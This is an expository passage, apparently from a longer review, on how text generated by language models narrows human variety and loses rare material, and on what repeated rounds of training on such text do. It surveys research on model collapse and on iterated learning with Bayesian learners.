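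Narrowing affects a text's arguments as well as its grammar. *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* (Wu and Khatua) compares real and generated replies to Reddit posts. One post asked whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives. A model gave a balanced answer when prompted plainly, and a more careful prompt got it to take a side, but it gave much the same reasons each time. Real users mocked the poster, objected that many people don't have the option of ignoring politics, or explained how downvoting distorts what everyone sees.

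Wu and Khatua then had Qwen3-8B score the replies by the average log-probability of their tokens, which is the code length per token with the sign reversed. Replies lie in a narrow high-probability band when the scoring model can predict nearly all of them fairly well and about equally well, so that their code lengths per token are short and similar.

Qwen's own replies lie in a narrow band of high probabilities almost by definition, because Qwen generated them by picking tokens it rated as likely. Replies from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, lay in the same band, while human replies spread across a much wider range of lower probabilities. Some of that spread has little value because it comes from typing errors and the names of local bars, which are also hard to predict. Even so, a student model trained on GPT-4o-mini's replies gets few examples of the kinds of reply that only people wrote.

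Wu and Khatua explain the overlap by citing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This can't be the whole explanation. Reality here includes what people post on Reddit, and a model that had converged on that would predict human replies, on average, at least as well as its own. What the two models share therefore leaves out much of how people write.

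The narrowness also makes generated replies easy to learn. Wu and Khatua used reinforcement learning to train one model to reproduce 10,000 generated replies and another to reproduce about 10,000 human ones. The first model's reward climbed steadily, while the second model's barely moved. A developer who tested only on generated data would have concluded that the method worked.

### Similar answers from different models

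Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for this overlap across more than 70 models. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They converted each answer to a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely the vectors matched, with 1 as a perfect match. The average similarity between a single model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models produced the same motto for a self-help page word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

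Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that these similarity scores are less dramatic than they look. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, and those score near zero because they share no subject. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs exceed 0.8 because both answers share a subject. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains. Neither group collected human answers to the same requests, so nobody knows how alike those would have been.

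Schaeffer and colleagues found that when 15 recent models were asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of their 750 answers compared it to a river. The next most common images were a sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver, each in under a fifth of the answers, and some answers used several metaphors. People have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so that image is certainly human. The pickpocket looks more like the models' own variation on the familiar image of time as a thief.

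The rarer metaphors do appear under an ordinary prompt, though, and Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the prompt. A generator's weights therefore contain more human variety than its default output shows. Some of the loss happens when the generator produces text, and a developer can still reduce that part.

Jiang and colleagues do not establish why the models are similar. They suggest that developers may share data sources, or that some models may have trained on text from others. In the second case, the text those models write is already the product of more than one round of generation.

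### Values

Surveys can show whose values a model's answers resemble. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. In one, respondents rate how well statements about loyalty, purity, equality and other moral concerns describe them. In the other, a section of the World Values Survey, they rate how justifiable actions such as divorce or euthanasia are. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of thousands of people in both countries.

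All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference. On the World Values Survey, Chinese models leaned towards American answers slightly less, but this difference was only a tenth the size of the lean itself. Asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese also changed little. The Chinese models answered this way even though China's government requires domestic models to embody socialist values. The cause could be English-language web text, which developers everywhere use, or training on the output of American models, but the surveys can't show which.

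A model's values can be closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's and still be far from both. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents from many countries. It used ten scales from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as security, benevolence, power and tradition. The models clustered at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the gap between models and people came from a difference in average scores, and the rest from differences in spread.

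Over repeated questioning, 11 of 21 representative models also varied less than the people of any single country varied among themselves. This is the right comparison for training data, since one generator may write text that would otherwise have come from millions of people. It is a little unfair as psychology, because one person questioned repeatedly would also vary less than a nation. The size of the shift is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues questioned the models under 625 designed scenarios that no survey respondent faced, and some of the distance may come from those scenarios.

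A questionnaire also differs from the text that students train on. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) examines something closer to that text, the morals of stories. People and GPT-4o each wrote the lesson of a story, and language models then labelled the values in each lesson. Security and benevolence were common in the human morals and even more common in GPT-4o's. Power, achievement and pleasure were less common in the human morals and rarer still in GPT-4o's. The pattern was the same whichever of two models did the labelling.

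So the copying is uneven in a predictable direction. A student model trained on these morals would correctly learn that people value kindness and safety, but it would see less of the view that the story shows how to get ahead.

### Models trained only on old text

It's hard to tell whether an ordinary model's habit came from human writing or from later training, because the web contains examples of nearly everything. This is easier with a model trained only on old text, since a plainly modern habit must have come from somewhere other than that text.

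In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a language model, talkie, that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. To make it conversational, they first fine-tuned it on questions and answers taken from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers to a range of requests, and trained talkie towards the answers Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and another Claude model.

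After reinforcement learning, an earlier and smaller version of talkie was "speaking in listicles", the numbered articles common on the web. Levine and colleagues conclude that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. In this kind of training, the judge only chooses among the student's own answers, so a modern format can spread even when the student never sees a modern listicle. The section on what prompts and rewards add returns to the effects of this selection.

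Some modern traces in Talkie came from later documents that had slipped into its training text with wrong dates or modern footnotes, rather than from Claude. These traces included information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern language out of fine-tuning as well. Their model, TypewriterLM, learned from text published between 1700 and 1913. Each answer in its fine-tuning examples could use only words from a particular old passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "thou", and a program removed any answer that used other words. Claude wrote the questions in one version, and TypewriterLM learned to write them in another.

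The resulting model, TypewriterLM, still follows instructions about as well as comparable old-text models. Its answers beat those of GPT-1900, an old-text model trained on answers that modern models had written freely, in 46.5% of paired comparisons. That is close to even, although TypewriterLM is about twice the size of GPT-1900 and a modern model did the judging. Modern answers therefore seem helpful but not essential for teaching an old-text model to converse.

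Luo and colleagues warn that modern social values may have leaked in without their noticing. TypewriterLM's knowledge of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 was easy to spot as a leak, but a leaked value is much harder to identify. If a model meant to represent 1913 writes that women should obviously have the vote, it may have picked up this view from a modern judge or from a suffragist.

Style is easier to test. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked models to write as people did between 1831 and 1930. One classifier estimated when each passage was written. Another, trained to tell real period prose from model-written imitations, measured how authentic the passages looked. On both scales, prose that a classifier can't distinguish from real period prose scores close to 100.

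| Model | Looks human-written | Matches the requested date |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 32.6 | 54.4 |
| Talkie, after tuning | 32.1 | 87.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 88.4 | 98.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.7 | 99.3 |

GPT-6 Astra matches the date almost perfectly but still scores low for authenticity. Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate whatever is most foreign to modern readers. Their nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and the women may be excessively pious. Both habits come from writers of the period, but the models use them far too often, much as they overuse rivers in metaphors about time.

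### Compression or post-training

The narrowing has two main explanations, with different consequences for the claim that generated data is still human. A generator might lose variety because it compresses human writing, in which case its text would be an incomplete but still human selection. Or the narrowing might come from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant. In that case, generators may already have a style that no group of people has ever had.

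Compression explains the loss of rare things better than the loss of common ones. Suppose one human reply in ten mocks the poster. A model that gives mockery a chance of one in a thousand needs on average 0.53 bits more to encode each reply than a model with the right proportions, while a model that gives it a chance of one in five needs only 0.05 bits more. The pretraining loss therefore pushes a model to keep anything reasonably common. Dropping something that occurs once in a million replies adds almost nothing to that loss, so a model with limited storage will lose it early. Compression can therefore account for a wrong opinion about Café Lestat, but it's a poor explanation for the absence of mockery.

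Sampling settings also reduce variety. For their main results, Jiang and colleagues excluded the least likely options for each token, which together held up to a tenth of the probability. But Ju and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged, and still found narrower distributions.

Niklaus and colleagues compared 1,000 word problems each from Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, both with 1.7 billion parameters. Of Qwen's problems, 115 opened with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. The models have about the same capacity for storing human writing, so capacity can't explain the difference, which suggests that it comes from their training. Only 68% of SmolLM2's problems had complete solutions, compared with 100% of Qwen's, but student models still learned more from SmolLM2's data.

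GPT-4.1's results in *Chronologic* are the best evidence that the narrow style isn't a fixed limit of compression. Fine-tuning on period text raised its authenticity score from 11.9 to 88.4 without making the model larger. The fine-tuned version got worse at some other tasks, such as filling in missing sentences. It may also be easier to pass a classifier than to convince a person. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), human readers could still tell a fine-tuned model's prose from real period prose.

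The results for Talkie suggest the opposite. Its base model had no post-training, yet the classifier rated its text no more human than text from the version tuned with Claude's help. Text from a language model of that size, trained on badly scanned books, may be detectable even without post-training. But the base model scored only 1.5 out of 100 on the task of filling in missing passages, so the classifier could have detected bad writing rather than a machine style.

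Post-training seems to cause more of the narrowing in common kinds of variation, and compression more of the loss of detail. But Talkie is the only model in these studies whose style researchers measured both before and after post-training. A better test would compare how much the sentences vary when a current model completes the same Wikipedia articles as a base model and as a finished assistant.

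## How repeated rounds lose rare material

A single round of generation narrows style and drops detail. If the next model trains on that text and then writes training text of its own, the losses can build up. Researchers call this model collapse, though they disagree about what the term covers. Some of the loss would occur even if every model were flawless, because each round draws a limited number of samples and may miss rare material.

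### Losing a phrase by chance

Suppose one in every 1,000 sentences in a human corpus contains a certain phrase. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 new sentences. The chance that none of them contains the phrase is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37.

The phrase appears once per batch on average, but some batches contain two or three copies and others contain none. If the next model learns frequencies by counting, it gives a missing phrase a probability of zero, and further sampling cannot bring the phrase back.

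Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long a phrase lasts when each model trains only on the previous model's output. If the phrase occurs λ times in the human corpus, the chance that it is still present after k rounds is about

1 − exp(−λ · g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k).

The formula gives these chances of survival:

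| Occurrences in the human corpus | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

The number of rounds a phrase lasts is roughly proportional to how often people used it. A phrase that occurs once has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round, whether a round has a thousand sentences or a trillion. Suresh and colleagues also ran the process on Wikipedia text, using simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. The number of distinct words that survived stayed close to their prediction.

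A phrase's expected frequency stays the same from round to round, even if the phrase is rare. But many phrases that start with a single occurrence disappear by chance, so those that last ten rounds must by then occur about six times each on average, which is too often.

Unlike a model that learns by counting, a neural language model gives almost any sentence some small probability, so it could write a lost phrase again. It might well recover a pun, because the words and the double meaning are still in its training text, but it is unlikely to recover the name of a village's only baker. Even the pun would come from the model's ability to generalise, since the text that people wrote is no longer there to learn from.

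### Losing spread

Quantities such as sentence length have a spread, and that shrinks too. The standard example is a Gaussian, or bell curve, which has a mean and a variance. Fit a bell curve to 100 samples by maximum likelihood, draw 100 new samples from the fitted curve, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so each estimate is too low, on average by a factor of 99/100. After 100 rounds the average variance left is

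0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

of the original. A few lucky runs hold that average up, and half of all runs end with less than about 13%.

Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the average variance constant. Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero in practically every run. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages one, but a fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the original variance. The average across runs stays constant because a shrinking number of them have very large variances. The mean drifts at random and settles as the variance disappears. A corpus whose sentences ran from five to sixty words would end up with sentences of nearly the same length, set by chance.

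With n samples per round, the spread of a distribution takes on the order of n rounds to disappear, so a large corpus protects its overall shape. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply similar reasoning to phrases. They estimate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of a total collapse to one outcome. This is reassuring only about total collapse, because a phrase that occurs once is still at risk in the first round.

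### The experiment that made collapse famous

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, brought the problem to wide attention. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about the rare parts of a distribution (its tails), from late collapse, in which the model's output barely resembles the original distribution.

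Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They first fine-tuned the model on the real articles. Then, for every block of 64 tokens in the training set, the model wrote the next 64, and those continuations became the training data for the next model. They repeated the chain five times with different random seeds and show outputs up to the ninth generation. They ran one version with none of the original data after the first round and another with a random 10% of it added each time.

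They measured perplexity on real articles. Fine-tuning on the real text had lowered it from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it had 34 equally likely options. Without original data, later models did noticeably worse than the first, though they kept some of what the first had learned. With 10% of the original data, the decline was minor. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the 2023 preprint of this work, perplexity rose, fell back and then levelled off between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's.

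The sample outputs look worse than those figures. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on church architecture. The fifth-generation model wrote a list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Across the whole output, Shumailov and colleagues found more text of the kind the first model rated as likely, which fits a loss of rare material. They also found some text that the first model would practically never have written, which random sampling from a perfect copy of that model cannot produce.

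The experiment doesn't isolate loss by chance. The models generated text with beam search, which tracks several continuations at once and keeps the most probable, so rare wordings would disappear much faster than under random sampling. But every model in the chain started from one that Meta had already pretrained, which probably slowed the decline.

The random seed used to generate training text can greatly affect how much variety a model loses. In *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026), models of one to four billion parameters trained on their own continuations of Wikipedia passages for three rounds. With the same seed in every round, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in StableLM-2-1.6B. When the researchers changed only the seed from round to round, the share ended at 0.95. The fixed seed had made the software use the same random draws for every text in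 a batch and in every round. Those draws favoured particular words at particular positions, training made the words more probable, and the same draws then favoured them even more. When each text had its own seed, all seven models that had quickly lost variety now kept it.

That doesn't make self-training safe, because three of the eight models still became incoherent within three rounds, even though their text contained plenty of different word sequences. Liu and Han also found signs of the seed problem in data from a published study of model collapse. Shumailov's models used a different decoding method, so the seed problem does not explain the result from those models. It is still a reason to distrust the speed of collapse in any single experiment.

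### Replacement and accumulation

All of these chains use replacement, which means discarding all or nearly all of the earlier training data each round. Under accumulation, developers keep the earlier data and add the new text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in linear regression, where the results can be derived exactly.

A regression model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. In the first round it learns the weights from T real examples whose answers include random noise of variance σ². The fitted model then writes new answers for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the next model learns from those. After n rounds, the expected error on real data is

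replacement: n · σ²d / (T − d − 1)

accumulation: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · σ²d / (T − d − 1).

Under replacement, each round's noise shifts the weights by its full amount, and the shift carries over to later rounds. Under accumulation, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data when it is added, so its noise shifts the weights only 1/i as far. Its contribution to the squared error therefore scales with 1/i², and the sum of those terms never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, however many rounds are run.

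Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could by itself explain the improvement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore considered a third case, in which the dataset grows just as fast but consists entirely of the latest model's output. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Rounds | Replacement | Replacement with a growing dataset | Accumulation |
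|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

More data slows the growth in error, but keeping the old data stops that growth, even though only 1% of the data is real by the hundredth round. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) gives a related result for individual runs rather than averages. In regression and Gaussian fitting, collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or remain in use.

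Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. When each new dataset replaced the earlier data, the loss on held-out stories rose for every model size. By the eighth round, one 125-million-parameter model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When they added the new data to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed level or fell. The experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, but GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, which limits what the result can show about human content.

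Their image experiment is more troubling. Under accumulation, a sequence of models trained on photographs of faces kept the main differences between people, such as gender, but apparently stopped producing glasses and other accessories. The error rose slowly, and much more slowly than under replacement. Models can therefore lose the minor details that the sampling argument predicts they will lose, even when the error is bounded or grows slowly.

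With accumulation, every sentence a person wrote stays in the training set, so the frequency of its phrases can fall but never reach zero. An error score does not capture this advantage. A counting model can also copy a phrase in any round, and for a phrase that occurs once, the chance that no copy has appeared after ten rounds is only about 5%. This protection depends on training on the whole collection. A developer who trains on a small random part of it may miss the sentence, but a later model can still learn from it as long as the archive exists.

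### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion: even 1% generated data can cause collapse, and mixing in real data does not generally prevent it. They also studied linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. When the number of training examples n is large, the error on real data in their simplest case is approximately

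σ²d/n + p²c².

Here p is the share of the data that is generated, and c² measures how far the rule that produced the generated answers is from the true rule. More data shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change the second, so past some point a larger dataset with the same mixture no longer helps. Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse.

The size of the second term matters as much as its existence. If 1% of the data are generated, the remaining error is a ten-thousandth of c², and if half are, it is a quarter of c². A developer who wants the best possible model might care about either error, but only the larger one would be likely to show in ordinary use.

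The two papers assume different kinds of error in the generated data. In Gerstgrasser's chain, a generator is wrong only because it learned from a limited number of noisy examples, so its errors are random and would disappear if each round had unlimited data. In Dohmatob's mixture, the generator is wrong in a fixed direction, and producing more text repeats the mistake. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ask whether error grows without limit over repeated rounds, while Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether it keeps falling as data increases. Both theorems can be true of the same model, because an error that settles at a constant level neither grows without limit nor keeps falling.

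Fixed errors seem the better assumption for a finished chat model. GPT-OSS's "Good luck!" sign-off, for example, would have been just as common in a larger sample. But linear regression exaggerates the consequences in one respect, because it has to find a single compromise between the real and generated answers. A language model can learn that forum posts and chatbot answers are different kinds of text and predict each accordingly. Experiments are needed to measure how far this separation protects the human part.

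The language-model evidence in *Strong Model Collapse* is suggestive but not decisive. Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on children's stories mixed with a model's imitations of them. Here too, an open model had written the "real" stories. Even moderate amounts of imitation made the GPT-2 models improve more slowly as data was added. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, or at least to become very slow.

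### Eight definitions of collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions in use. Their classification is useful, although two of them, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper and so are participants in the dispute.

Three definitions require a rise in average error on real data, which must be catastrophic in one, unlimited in another, and of any size in the third. A fourth, used in Dohmatob's result, concerns the scaling law, the rate at which error falls as training data increase. None of the four directly measures whether human content survives, because forgetting rare things barely changes average error.

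Three other definitions bear on human content. One is the disappearance of variance, as in the Gaussian example. Another is the loss or blurring of whole categories, which researchers call modes. For example, a model might stop writing limericks, or write them all as ordinary rhyming verse. The third is the disappearance of the tails. The last of the eight definitions is the appearance of material that the original distribution did not contain, such as red-tailed jackrabbits. A text could score badly on that definition without having lost anything.

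Researchers can read the same graph in opposite ways, depending on how they define collapse. In one experiment that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had levelled off. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the expected distance between the original distribution and a repeatedly refitted Gaussian grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues show that this growth comes from the wandering mean, though it could easily be mistaken for an effect of the vanishing tails.

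*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) also distinguishes the average over many chains of models from the outcome of a single chain. In the Gaussian example, nearly every chain loses its spread, even when the average variance stays constant. The single-chain outcome is the relevant one for developers, who can't afford to train a thousand parallel chains and average them.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, as of 2025 the theorems about replacement and accumulation covered only average error, and nobody had connected the loss of tails or modes to how developers retain data. They predicted that average error will not rise catastrophically under realistic conditions, but that models will lose some rare material and some modes, to an unknown extent. This forecast is weaker support for the claim that generated data is still human than the headline that collapse is avoidable.

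### How much human data is enough

Recent work has not settled how much generated data causes collapse or how much real data is needed to limit it. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report that a small proportion of generated data can induce collapse (1% is enough in one analysis), but that accumulating real data can mitigate it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that a Gaussian model collapses when generated data replaces real data, and concludes that even 1% real data changes the result qualitatively. Much of the difference comes from how collapse is defined. A small amount of real data can stop errors from growing indefinitely, but it cannot remove a fixed error introduced by the generated data.

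Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, ask how much fresh human data must arrive each round to keep a model near the human distribution. They describe the model by a list θ of the probabilities it gives to each possible output, and the change in that list over time by

dθ/dt = [τ(θ) − θ] + μ(θ₀ − θ) + training error.

θ₀ is the corresponding list for people, and μ is the number of human items added for each generated one. τ(θ) is the list after the temperature setting has acted on it. A temperature below 1 makes likely outputs even likelier. The first term then pushes the model towards its favourite outputs, while the second pulls it back towards what people write.

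Their theorem gives a value of μ that guarantees stability. This value depends on the probability of the rarest item people write, and it is larger than earlier work had implied. For outputs sampled at temperature 1, with a rarest item of probability 1 in 1,000, the formula gives more than two million human items for each generated one. Nobody trains with that ratio. The *K2-Horizon* corpus, for example, has about 1.2 tokens of other text for each synthetic one. But the theorem states a sufficient condition, so less human data may be enough. At temperature 1 the first term of the equation is zero, so if training is also exact, any steady supply of human data eventually brings the model back to θ₀, however small its share. In practice, a generator that distorts its sources more needs more human text to correct it.

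*The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) measured perplexity over ten rounds of retraining on C4, a large collection of web text, with between 10% and 90% generated data. The logarithm of perplexity rose by about 0.181 times the number of rounds times the square of the generated share. By that formula, ten rounds raise perplexity by 2% when the generated share is 10%, and by 57% when it is 50%. Dohmatob's formula also depends on the square of the generated share. Ten rounds are too few to tell whether the rise would eventually level off, and because perplexity is an average, it can hide the loss of rare material.

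The percentage of human text that a developer keeps doesn't show whether rare material survives. A developer could keep 90% of the human corpus and still lose the only account of a local custom. Keeping very little human text, but choosing it for its rarity, could preserve far more of what a generator would be likely to drop. Filtering the generated text can remove errors, but it can't restore a missing document. Human-written seed texts can bring new details into each round, but the web pages that developers collect as fresh human data increasingly include text from earlier models.

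### What replaces the lost material

In the counting model, other human phrases replace the ones that are lost. The text becomes less representative of people as a whole, but a person wrote every phrase in it. A chain of such models could end up repeating a single human sentence forever, and the chance that a given sentence is the one repeated equals its frequency at the start.

Language models also add material of their own, such as the jackrabbits, and we can't predict from the sampling argument what they will add. Two chains of models could lose the same rare phrases at the same rate while one drifts towards commonplaces that most people would recognise and the other towards habits that no person has. The direction depends on the models' inductive bias, which we can't determine by counting what has disappeared.

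## Where repeated rounds lead: human tendencies or the model's own

People also learn their language from others who learned it the same way. Cognitive scientists call this iterated learning and have long studied how it changes a language. Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, traces the method back to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who in 1932 had one person memorise a story or picture and reproduce it, then passed the reproduction to the next person and watched what changed. A theorem about such chains predicts that the learners' tendencies determine what the chain eventually produces. In a chain of models, whether the result is still human therefore depends on where the models' tendencies come from.

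### The convergence theorem

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved the theorem for learners who follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner considers a set of hypotheses, for example possible grammars. Before seeing any data, it gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h), called its prior. After seeing data d, it revises these probabilities to

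p(h|d) = p(d|h) · p(h) / p(d),

called the posterior. The learner then samples: it picks one hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. The theorem states that in a long chain, the chance of a learner holding hypothesis h approaches p(h), whatever the first data were.

The main step of the proof is short. Suppose the current learner's chance of holding each hypothesis already equals the prior. Its data then have the overall probabilities p(d), and the next learner's chance of holding h is

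Σ p(h|d) · p(d) = Σ p(d|h) · p(h) = p(h),

with both sums running over all possible data. So a chain that reaches the prior stays there. It gets there from any starting point as long as learners can eventually move from every hypothesis to every other. If speakers never slipped and no sentence fitted two grammars, learners would keep the first grammar forever. Otherwise the first data influence the chain once, while the prior influences every round.

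For example, suppose learners choose between two past tenses of "wring". They find the regular form easier, so they give "wringed" a prior of 0.8 and "wrung" 0.2. Each learner hears the verb once from the previous one, who uses its own form 90% of the time and slips into the other form 10% of the time. The first speaker holds "wrung". If the next learner hears "wrung", its posterior for "wringed" is

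0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.308.

If the learner hears a slip, its posterior for "wringed" is 0.973, so its overall chance of adopting "wringed" is 0.9 × 0.308 + 0.1 × 0.973, or about 0.37. The table continues the calculation, and its last column gives the results when each learner hears the verb three times.

| Learner | Chance of "wringed" after one example | Chance of "wringed" after three examples |
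|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 2nd | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 3rd | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 10th | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 50th | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Individual chains keep changing after that, but the changes balance. Out of 1,000 long chains, about 800 have a learner who says "wringed". In the next round, about 75 of those switch to "wrung", and about 75 of the other 200 switch to "wringed".

Using more data in every round slows convergence to the prior but doesn't prevent it if the amount stays constant. However, Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, prove that a slight, steady increase in training from one learner to the next can be enough to preserve the original language. Developers have tended to train each new model on more text than the last, so convergence to the prior isn't inevitable for their models.

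People behave roughly as the theorem predicts. In an experiment reported by Kalish (2007), participants learned how one quantity depends on another, and each participant's answers became the examples for the next. The chains settled on a relationship that reflected the participants' biases. According to Smith, though, the outcome matches the prior exactly only in restricted cases, and it is still unknown what happens when learners in one community have different biases. This open question matters for language models because developers often train a model on text from several others.

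### Learners that pick the most probable hypothesis

A learner might instead always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior, which Griffiths and Kalish call maximising. In the example, a maximising learner who hears "wrung" once chooses "wrung", because its posterior is 0.69, and one who hears "wringed" chooses "wringed". Since every learner chooses the form they hear and slips are equally likely in both directions, each form has a 50% chance in the long run, and the prior of 0.8 has no effect on this result. If the prior were above 0.9, a single "wrung" could never outweigh it, and every later learner would choose "wringed".

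Maximising can also turn a slight preference into a strong one. Suppose half the learners hear nothing that distinguishes the two forms. A maximising learner in that position always chooses the form with the higher prior, even if the prior is only 0.51. From Griffiths and Kalish's formula, the long-run share of "wringed" is then

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.92.

With the same prior of 0.51, learners who sample would end up at 0.51.

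Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) apply the maximising version to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*. They argue that when models with the same prior learn from each other's output, the chain settles on a hypothesis at a peak of that prior. If two good hypotheses are almost equally probable, the slightly less probable one disappears. If a filter removes hypotheses that fail at some task, the chain settles on a peak among those that remain.

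This result is stated too strongly. The maximising learners in the example have a clear favourite, yet they end up evenly split between the two forms. Griffiths and Kalish describe the general outcome more cautiously, as a spread of hypotheses centred roughly on the most probable one. But Ren and colleagues also tested their predictions and report that the experiments support them. In one task, a model saw which objects turned on a light, wrote down a rule and made up new examples from it. Another copy of the model then inferred the rule from those examples. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x7B, which learned from examples in the prompt with no change to their weights.

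It isn't clear which kind of learner a language model resembles. Training searches for one set of weights that fits the data well, and Griffiths and Kalish note that researchers can interpret such methods as maximising. But a model can also give both "wrung" and "wringed" some probability and write each part of the time. If its predictions average over the hypotheses in this way, its data behave as they would with sampling. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the theorem to measure a model's default expectations by running chains of prompts, but cautions that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners. The theorem can therefore indicate the direction of change, but not exact percentages for real models.

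### Where a model's prior comes from

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that affects how easily a learner adopts a hypothesis, including limits on memory, general learning methods and data from other subjects, so a prior does not have to be innate. A model's prior therefore depends on its state at the start of each round.

Suppose each round starts with the same base model, pretrained on human text, and fine-tunes it on the previous round's output. Human writing then largely determines the prior. The base model assigns a higher probability to some sentences, opinions and story endings because people wrote them more often. Even if every trace of the first fine-tuning data disappears, the chain moves towards tendencies that came mostly from people, though they may include distortions that the network introduced.

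If each round starts from random weights and trains only on generated text, the prior comes from the architecture (the arrangement of computations inside the model) and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its weights). The human content of the first dataset could last for many rounds if each round used enough data, but nothing would restore it once it was lost.

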